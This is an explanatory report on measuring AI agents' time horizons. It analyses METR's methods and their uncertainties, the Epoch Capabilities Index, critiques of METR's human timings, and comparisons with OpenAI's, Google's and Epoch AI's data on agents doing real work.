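To see whether the trend was peculiar to software and similar technical work, METR converted results from existing benchmarks in other domains into time horizons. The conversion requires an estimate of how long each benchmark's tasks take people. It also requires the slope β of the success curve, because many benchmarks come with only an overall score, and a single score can't determine both β and the horizon. Rearranging the odds equation from earlier gives

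h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark whose tasks all take a person 30 minutes. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, so its horizon is two hours if β is 1, but only one hour if β is 2. METR could estimate β roughly where a domain had at least two benchmarks. Even then the benchmarks differed in more than the length of their tasks, so the horizons are much less exact than those from METR's own suite. (Self-driving was easier, because the average time between failures already serves as a measure.)

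METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons in science questions, contest mathematics and software ranged from 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was typical, with a horizon of about 100 minutes at the time and a doubling time of about four months since 2024.

These rates are only loosely similar. A horizon that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every two months grows 64-fold. The study still shows that fast exponential growth extended beyond the tasks METR had chosen, and it covers some tests that other organisations designed for other purposes.

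Horizon lengths differed far more than their growth rates did. In visual computer use, where an agent operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, partly because models were poor at perceiving the screen. A software horizon of 100 minutes would correspond to a visual computer use horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes.

If two domains grow at the same rate, a gap in level is the same as a delay. A domain whose horizon is r times shorter is behind by

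T × log₂ r.

If time horizons double every four months, a horizon 40 times shorter is 21 months behind, and one 100 times shorter is 27 months behind. Agents would be able to do in visual computer use roughly what they could do in software two years earlier. The delay would stay at two years as long as both horizons kept doubling every four months, though the gap in minutes would keep widening.

People who delegate work therefore need to know the time horizon for their own kind of task, which they can't infer from a growth rate shared across domains. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent with a week-long horizon in software could have a horizon of less than an hour in a domain where horizons are 100 times shorter.

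### Why a capability index has no doubling time

Calculating a time horizon requires knowing how long each task takes a human, and most benchmarks lack this data. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need it, and is also meant to get around saturation, where strong models all score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that benchmarks also fail at the bottom of the scale, where a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. Models now pass through the useful middle range so quickly that no single benchmark can show a long trend.

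Their solution is to stitch many benchmarks together by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. The statistical model is

p = σ(α(C − D)),

where p is the model's expected score, C is its capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. None of these values is known beforehand. The researchers look for the set of values that best reproduces all the scores they have.

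Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, an easy one and a hard one. An older model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. Since σ(1) is about 0.73 and σ(−2) is about 0.12, its capability is 1 point above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 points below the hard one's. A newer model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty and is 2 points above the older model's. That puts it 3 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty, so it should score σ(3), or about 95%, on that benchmark. Both models can be placed on one scale without running the newer one on the easy benchmark.

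The scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the two models in the example have capabilities of 1 and 3, and the newer one appears three times as capable. Add 100 to everything and they have 101 and 103, a difference of about 2%. Both versions fit the data equally well, so neither "twice the capability" nor a doubling time has any meaning on the index. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because multiplying every C and D by ten and dividing every α by ten leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

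METR's success curve has the same form as the ECI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty, although METR's slope varies by agent while the ECI's varies by benchmark. But METR measures difficulty by human working time, which has a real zero, so doubling is meaningful for a horizon but not for an ECI score.

Defining a doubling as a doubling of the odds of success would not repair the index. By the equation above, the odds double when the index rises by (ln 2)/α points. Because α varies between benchmarks, the same rise would count as one doubling on one benchmark and two on another.

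An index can still show whether progress has sped up, because shifting or stretching its scale doesn't change the ratio of points gained in one year to points gained in the next. METR made such a comparison for AECI, a benchmark index that Anthropic uses. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the 1.9-fold acceleration. METR's November update on public models also includes an index, the MCI, alongside the time horizons.

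Such comparisons assume that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark data may not justify this. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but a small gain in score could reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. If benchmarks can only rank models, they can't show whether progress is speeding up. This objection applies to the ECI, which gets its equal steps by assuming that scores follow a logistic curve. It applies less strongly to time horizons. A two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but as Nguyen and Fithian found, equal multiples of human time are not always equally hard for AI.

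It therefore helps to compare several measures with different weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three metrics, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but none on a fourth, WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 sets models unusual machine learning problems without external tools, a set-up that developers have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. That could explain the difference, and it would mean that the recent speed-up is strongest where developers can check answers automatically and have trained their models hardest. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so it could easily have missed an acceleration there.

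## How uncertain are the estimates?

METR can estimate the growth rate of time horizons much more precisely than the horizon of any one model. A model's horizon could be wrong by a factor of three without making the trend meaningless. But the steady trend is no reason to take a single estimate at face value. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, admitted in a January 2026 note for METR to having no idea whether the true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half.

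Errors in the human times affect the growth rate only if the percentage error differs between short and long tasks. If every human time in the suite were ten times too long, the trend line would be higher than it should be but have the same slope, so only the date when it reaches a given length would change. Ten times is about 3.3 doublings, so any milestone would come about 23 months later than estimated with a doubling time of seven months, or 12 months later with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

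Now suppose that the error grows with length, so that a task that really takes t minutes goes into the suite as c × t^k minutes. The horizons stretch in the same way:

log₂ h(measured) = log₂ c + k × log₂ h(true).

The constant c moves the trend line up or down. The exponent k multiplies its slope, so the true doubling time is k times the measured one. For example, METR might have the right times for one-minute tasks but estimate eight hours for tasks that take 96 minutes, which is five times too long. Then c is 1 and k is about 1.35, so if the measured doubling time were 131 days, the true one would be 177 days.

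### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14 and a half hours. In March it fixed a regularization mistake in its analysis, and the estimate for the same model fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR then left out the tasks that anyone can find online, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The mistake was a penalty on steep success curves, which made every fitted curve a little too flat. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest available tasks, and flattening the curve moves that crossing to a longer task length. For weak models, flattening moves the crossing to a shorter task length. The mistake therefore made growth look slightly too fast. Correcting it lowered recent horizons by at most 20%, or about a third of a doubling, whereas horizons have doubled more than six times since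 the first GPT-4.

The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is a much bigger problem. Its ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is 13 months of progress at the latest growth rate. It is also lopsided, extending from the central estimate down by a factor of about 2.3 and up by a factor of 5.5. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR's chart for cutting off the top of this interval, which hid how far ahead of the trend the model might be.

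Saturation makes the uncertainty lopsided, because TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Some bootstrap samples happen to contain few of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. In those samples, the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond 30 hours, where there are no results to constrain it.

The curve for Opus 4.6 is also unusually flat. Its 80% horizon is about an hour and ten minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, which implies a slope β of about 0.6. With that slope, if the model succeeded on 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would be nearly 24 hours. TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a difference of ten percentage points on them is about three tasks.

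That is why METR warned in May that TH1.1 readings above 16 hours were unreliable. A reading of 20 hours or 40 would mainly mean that the agent had passed nearly every task. Adding long tasks helps. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called for longer tasks, and Opus 4.6 came out that month.

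The drop to seven hours shows how much an estimate can depend on a few tasks. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench. On four of those five, Opus 4.5 succeeded in a quarter of its runs on average, and Opus 4.6 in about 97%. These four tasks account for most of the nearly five-hour difference between the two estimates. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve making something run faster or score higher. METR therefore suspects that the high scores are real, and that the suite has too few long tasks to average out one model's particular strengths.

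Earlier estimates had the same weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading models had time horizons between one and four hours, the suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

METR may be able to tell two models apart even when their intervals overlap. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously better. But both models took the same tasks, so their estimates share many of the same errors. Kwa says that comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more certain than the individual horizons, though still too rough to show whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

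### Where the errors come from

In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry on how much its time horizon estimates depend on choices in the analysis. The table shows how much each choice changes the estimates for recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | often a factor of 2 either way | – |
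| Shape of the success curve | other reasonable curves make it up to 35% shorter | up to 100% longer |
| Public tasks | leaving them out usually changes it by 5–10%, but makes it 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 | shorter for most recent models |
| Noise in the human times | correcting for it might make it about 30% shorter (anywhere from 0 to 60%) | about 20% longer (0 to 50%) |

Barry considers the choice of tasks the most important of these, and METR's confidence intervals already allow for it.

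The shape of the curve matters because agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. If METR's logistic curve is steep, it predicts almost certain success on those tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The penalty for a failure is −ln(0.001), or about 6.9 points, where the curve predicted 99.9% success, compared with 2.3 points where it predicted 90%. These failures therefore tend to flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong model and shortens its 80% horizon.

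An agent's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve, which shouldn't happen with a good measure of ability. Barry demonstrated this by editing the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edit only improved the record, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

Barry then tried eleven other ways to fit the success rates, including a curve that never predicts more than 99.5% success and a simple rolling average. The resulting time horizons for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. To see which methods predicted best, Barry fitted each one leaving out one family of tasks, then predicted the results on that family. The most accurate method was simpler than METR's usual one and gives all models the same slope. Its accuracy suggests that METR doesn't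 have enough data to estimate a separate slope for each model. This method puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over eight hours.

The human times are noisy as well. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. These random errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks, because the tasks with the longest listed times tend to be those whose times are too high. If a five-hour task is listed at 15 hours, an agent that passes it gets credit for a 15-hour task.

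Barry tried two corrections. The first, capping every task at eight hours, shortened recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. For the second, Barry added noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to data without noise. This put Opus 4.6's horizon at 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks only, at the bottom of METR's published interval. These numbers are very rough. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%.

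This correction hardly changes the horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it would also slow the measured growth a little. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.5 months. The correction cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, or more than four hours, which raises the doubling time by less than two weeks, to about 4.9 months.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. They also allowed tasks that take humans equally long to differ in difficulty, and estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from which of 26 AIs passed it.

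The model also allows for the fact that an AI's repeated runs on a task tend to have the same result. If the runs were independent, an AI should pass all or fail all of its runs on a task about 60% of the time, but this happens 83% of the time. Running an AI eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a horizon in this range is hard to estimate precisely. If 15-minute tasks are only slightly harder than 4-minute ones, a small gain in ability is enough to move the horizon from 4 minutes to 15.

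Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those AIs fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest AIs, so the re-analysis does little to settle the horizon of Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

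Their model also gives each AI an ability score with no unit, like a score on the ECI. Oddly, when they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own re-estimated horizons did. METR's line may therefore track general ability on the suite better than it tracks human time. If so, the chart is a better guide to whether AI is improving steadily than to what an agent can do with a ten-minute task.

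### Who METR timed, and how

Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) that the flaws are too serious for any of these repairs to fix. The main criticism is of the human completion times. According to Witkin, the HCAST researchers recruited 140 people, mostly through the professional networks of METR's staff, and the original study had only about three successful timings per task. Witkin objects that so few people, drawn from one social circle, can't show how long a task takes software engineers in general, let alone humans in general.

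Witkin also argues that METR's pay scheme encouraged people to work slowly. They earned $50 to $100 an hour. Those who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest got a further bonus of their full rate times that average. For someone earning $80 an hour on a task that takes two hours on average, success adds $80 and being fastest adds $160. With three people competing, an average worker's chance of the speed bonus is worth only about $53, less than the $80 they would be sure to earn by working an extra hour.

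Witkin is right that people could earn more on a single task by working slowly. But someone who finishes early can start another task at the same hourly rate, with a chance at another bonus. Slowing down makes sense only when no more work is available. METR worried about the opposite, that people gave up too early so they could move on to another task.

Witkin's critique cites the original study's finding that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long on some real issues from METR's own code as the engineers who maintained it. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* adds that the AI results on these issues agreed with the main findings only when METR used the contractors' times. Using the maintainers' times would shrink a 12-hour horizon to between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours.

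METR accepts that maintainers work faster than its contractors, but not the conclusion drawn from this. It defines the horizon by how long tasks take a skilled person who is new to the project, and says its times are probably too long for experts doing equivalent work in their day-to-day jobs. The gap of five to 18 times is mostly a difference between two kinds of worker, and doesn't show that METR timed either of them wrongly. The maintainers' time is more relevant to an employer choosing between an agent and the engineer who wrote the code, and the contractors' time to someone hiring a freelancer.

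Witkin also argues that models may have seen the solutions during training, a problem known as contamination. Of the 35 task families from the original study that Witkin could check, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. Barry's March note partly answers this by showing that leaving out the tasks METR had published barely changed the horizon of most models. But this test can't rule out that a model saw the solution to a problem METR never published, for instance because somebody else had set a similar one.

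METR did not comment before *Against the METR graph* appeared, but Kwa's note, published the same month, addresses many of the same issues. Kwa concedes that top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors, and that other reasonable conventions for human times could change the horizons by more than 25%. Some of those conventions, such as accounting for failed attempts, would lengthen the horizons. Kwa defends METR by arguing that it was consistent, and that the slope of the long-run trend always mattered more than the horizon of any particular model.

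Witkin anticipated this defence and argued that the errors vary with task length. Nearly everybody takes about the same time on a very short task, but the right specialist might finish a long one far sooner than METR's contractors. More accurate timings would then reduce the measured lengths of long tasks most, and the true doubling time would be longer than estimated. The objection is relevant because only an error that varies with task length can change the growth rate.

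But some of Witkin's own evidence points the other way. Witkin notes that in short tasks, people spent a large share of their time on instructions and submission rules. This overhead lengthens short tasks proportionally more than long ones, so removing it would spread the task lengths further apart and make growth look faster.

In the comments on the Transformer article, a reader objected that the chart clearly contains some information, so it should change people's views at least a little. Witkin answered that "the proper update is zero" for anyone who already accepts that AI is getting better at software engineering, because the data are too noisy to show how fast. The reader also pointed to METR's finding of similar growth in other domains. Witkin replied that those benchmarks share many of the same faults, including guesses at how long tasks take humans, and that developers train their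 models hard for all of them.

### How far the growth rate could move

We can use Witkin's own numbers to test the claim that nothing can be learned about speed. Suppose the early horizons are right, but METR's times for long tasks are too high, so it overstates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how this would affect the doubling times measured from GPT-2 (February 2019, with a horizon of about two seconds) and from GPT-4o (May 2024, about five minutes).

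| Overstatement of Opus 4.5's horizon | Doubling time since GPT-2 | Doubling time since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.1 months | 3.1 months |
| 2 times | 6.6 months | 3.7 months |
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 5.0 months |
| 18 times | 9.0 months | 10 months |

Even an 18-fold error, the worst figure in Witkin's critique, would lengthen the long-run doubling time only from six months to nine, because the horizon grew almost ten-thousandfold over that period. The estimates therefore still justify some change in belief. Over the shorter period, the same error would more than triple the doubling time, because the horizon grew only 64-fold.

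The recent speed-up is therefore less certain than the long-run trend. A twofold or fivefold error would still leave growth since GPT-4o faster than growth since 2019, and only an overstatement of about 15 times would make the two equal. But nearly half of the doublings since GPT-4o were between horizons of five and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder than shorter ones. A speed-up within 2025 is even less certain, because Opus 4.5's horizon was only about five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

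Tom Cunningham of METR raised this concern about the long tasks. METR had timed people on six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, but on only five of the 31 in TH1.1. Most of the long tasks that separate the newest models therefore have estimated lengths. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025. TH2 still has this problem, because METR also estimated the lengths of its much longer new tasks, according to Newsroom America.

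In November 2026 ErnestScribbler tested how much uncertainty in the human times affects the overall trend. The analysis accounted for tasks that METR had timed only once or twice, tasks whose times were only estimated, and failed attempts. This widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%, far from the "enormous" uncertainty that Witkin predicted. Counting failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%, about as much as Barry's correction for noise shortened them.

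ErnestScribbler also considered what would happen if METR's contractors were all unusually fast or unusually slow. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The true horizon of Opus 4.6 could then be anywhere from about five to 28 hours, even if METR had unlimited tasks. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

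*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different models to the TH1.1 data and also found that they agree about past growth but disagree strongly about the future. It argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten, far more than Barry's alternatives suggest.

Changing the definition of the horizon can give a very different growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success rate with that of METR's human contractors, which falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is then the longest task on which the AI is still more reliable than the contractors, and it doubles every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8. The change acts like an error that grows with task length, because the AI needs a lower success rate on longer tasks. The result depends heavily on METR's record of human failures, many of which had causes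 that don't apply to an AI, so it is a poor basis for replacing METR's estimate.

ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger contractors. If so, the listed times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have been growing faster than METR reports, the opposite of what Witkin fears. Nobody outside METR can check this without data on who did which task, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

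## Does the trend hold for real work?

AI agents are quickly getting better at ordinary work, but the work tasks they can complete are much shorter than METR's time horizons suggest. In Faisal's account of METR's November update, the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

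### How test tasks differ from ordinary work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, so that they are fair to the agents and the people it times. The instructions state what counts as success, and a program can usually check it. Most jobs aren't like this. An employee asked to speed up a slow program may first have to find out who uses it, which parts must not change, and why a colleague's earlier attempt failed. Much of that information is in old conversations or people's memories. METR adds that real jobs tend to involve dealing with other people, and that no program can score the results.

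METR also bases its human times on newcomers, who lack context and can take several times as long as a project's maintainers. A two-hour task in its suite might therefore take an experienced employee much less than two hours.

Kwa and colleagues at METR scored tasks for messiness and found that agents did worse on the messier ones. But success on messy and less messy tasks had improved at similar rates, which is some of the best evidence that the growth rate also applies to messy work. The evidence is limited because even the messiest task had to be clear enough for METR to time people on it and score the result.

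In later work, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when the whole result is judged instead of only what a program can score. Code can pass every automatic test and still be badly documented, or so tangled that nobody wants to maintain it. An automatic score covers only the requirements that somebody thought to write a test for, and an employer usually cares about the others too. (METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment, on which Newsroom America reports that models fell short of people.)

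### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) draws its figures from actual work that the company's researchers handed to agents from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long they would take a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably makes the agents look better than they are, because the outcome of a clear task is easier to establish than that of a vague one.

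The November figures count a task as a success only if nobody intervened. In the six months before the September report, this rule would have cut the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks by more than half, because more than half of the successes involved at least one intervention.

It also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that description and still fail most day-long tasks when it works alone.

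Between March and October, the unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of the improvement may not come from better models. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. The changed mix could also have hidden some progress if, as agents improved, researchers gave them harder tasks of the same length.

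Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Both are technical jobs at the same company, so even a horizon measured on real work can be a poor predictor of success on a particular task.

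Internal figures in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon imply that its agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes, according to ratios that the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated from them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and concluded that AI was automating some parts of the work but humans remained involved.

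### Turning success rates into horizons

OpenAI's success rates can be put on roughly the same scale as METR's with the success curve from earlier, p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. Suppose that the typical task in each group lies at the geometric middle of its range, which is 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter group and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer one. In October, the odds of success were 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 on the shorter tasks and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 on the longer ones. Doubling the length therefore divided the odds by 1.58, and since 2^0.66 = 1.58, β is about 0.66. The 50% horizon is then

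h = 170 minutes × 0.85^(1/0.66) ≈ 133 minutes.

The same calculation for March gives a steeper curve and a shorter horizon.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2 times |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| Implied slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

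The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, which is a doubling time of about five months. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months. Because the published success rates are whole percentages, the true doubling time could be from about four to six months, and the changing mix of tasks adds further uncertainty.

The 80% horizons are much less certain. They depend on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes, and rounding alone could change them by a quarter or more. Still, they show how agents can complete nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks and yet be 80% reliable only on very short ones. In October the odds of success rose slowly as tasks got shorter, so reaching 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, required a much shorter task.

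### Naam's comparison

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data like these contradict the best-known forecasts. He compares the companies' 80% horizons with those forecasters would have expected from METR's trend, and with AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 that predicted rapid progress towards superintelligence.

| Expected 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's internal figure |
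|---|---|---|
| Converted from the ECI score of the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from the ECI frontier on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and dividing by 177 gives about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes estimated above. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

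The expected horizons in the first and last rows are estimates based on scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not METR measurements. The ECI covers many models that METR hasn't tested. This kind of conversion uses the models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon to estimate how the horizon rises with the score, then predicts horizons for the rest from their ECI scores.

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If horizons double every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, each doubling is worth about four points. A 33-fold gap in horizons is about five doublings, which equals 21 points or a year and a half of progress.

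### How well the comparison holds up

Naam lists three objections to his argument: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

The ECI is a weak basis for estimating a time horizon, because it has no natural unit and the newest models lie beyond the range where METR's older horizons are reliable. But ordinary error in the scores is too small to produce a 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the model o1-mini, for example, is about five points wide, equivalent to little more than one doubling of the horizon.

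We can also make this comparison without the ECI. METR measured an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. That is already six times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes, for a model eight months older than the October data. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months after that, it would have reached about five and a half hours by October, or 27 times the internal figure. METR's trend therefore implies a ratio close to Naam's 33.

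The 133-fold gap is much less reliable. By the same calculation, METR's trend gives an 80% horizon of about 4.5 hours on 1 September, not 26.7 hours. To reach 26.7 hours by then, the horizon would have had to double every month and a half since Opus 4.6. Either one model was far above the trend or the conversion is inaccurate at the top of the scale.

Anthropic's lead could explain part of the difference between those two ratios. The 33-fold gap compares OpenAI's results with the expected horizon of OpenAI's own model, so it doesn't depend on how good Anthropic's models are. The 133-fold gap uses the best model from any company and is four times as large, equivalent to a lead of about seven months at METR's latest rate.

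Some evidence points to a lead. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic also estimates that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It can't be converted into a horizon or compared with OpenAI's success rates. Naam fairly complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

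Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for the comparison. METR checked that at least one person could complete each of its HCAST tasks. Nobody checks ordinary work requests this way, and some may be impossible for employees too because they require data that doesn't exist or an improvement that can't be made.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the possible ones. That raises the required odds of success on those tasks from 4:1 to 16:1. With a slope of 0.66, the 80% horizon becomes eight times shorter, while the 50% horizon falls by only about 40%. If 20% or more of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

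Errors in the estimated task lengths also make the fitted curve too flat. If some tasks listed at ten minutes really take an hour, agents will seem to fail easy work. METR's data have this problem too, but METR timed people on most of its tasks, whereas OpenAI estimated the times.

The two scales may also measure different people's time. METR's hours are those of a skilled newcomer. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the project, its tasks would look longer on METR's scale. METR found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers on issues in its own code. At that ratio, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a newcomer one to 3.6 hours, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to between two- and sevenfold. This correction is speculative, because the ratio comes from a handful of issues in one organisation's code and OpenAI says only that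 it estimates the time "a human" would take.

Naam is right that an employer can't read METR's horizons as hours of an employee's work, but his evidence doesn't fully support his title. METR's chart can be accurate for the tasks and people it describes and still be a bad guide to what agents do inside a company.

### Real work at Epoch AI

Naam's comparison combines data that different organisations collected in different ways. A more direct test is to give current models real work and check whether the result is good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models at Epoch AI on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores.

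This is awkward for anyone who wants to use the ECI to predict performance at work, since the same organisation produces the index. But failing to meet a standard doesn't show how far short the work fell. A draft that needs ten minutes of corrections and one that has to be thrown away both fail, though only the first saves time. A single trial also can't show how fast models are approaching the standard.

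OpenAI's researchers also had mixed views of agents. According to The Rundown AI, those interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Median agent use in October was worth $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices.

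People may use agents heavily despite a modest success rate if a failed attempt wastes little and is easy to spot. A researcher can start four agents, keep the one useful result and discard the rest. The company's computing bill will then reflect demand for agents, but not how often an agent can be trusted to finish a job alone.

### People and agents working together

When people and agents work together, the useful measure is how much sooner they finish. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured this by asking every participant to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time.

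People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. People were randomly assigned to a model because otherwise the best researchers might all pick the newer one and make it look better than it is. Using one fixed task also avoids the changing mix of tasks that complicates OpenAI's figures.

The 1.8 speed-up compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It could also depend on the time limit, because most of the easy improvements to a script come early. If the Opus 4.6 group had stopped making progress after five hours, it would have reached its eight-hour result in five, and the speed-up would be only about 1.1.

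The choice of task probably favoured the newer model as well. A script's running time is easy to measure, so both the participants and the agents could tell at once whether a change had helped. METR's suite already contains tasks of this kind, and recent models do unusually well on them. The pilot is good evidence that better models can help people finish a checkable task sooner, but a researcher deciding which problem to work on gets no such feedback. (METR has separately studied whether AI is accelerating research across the whole of Anthropic.)

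### Level and growth rate

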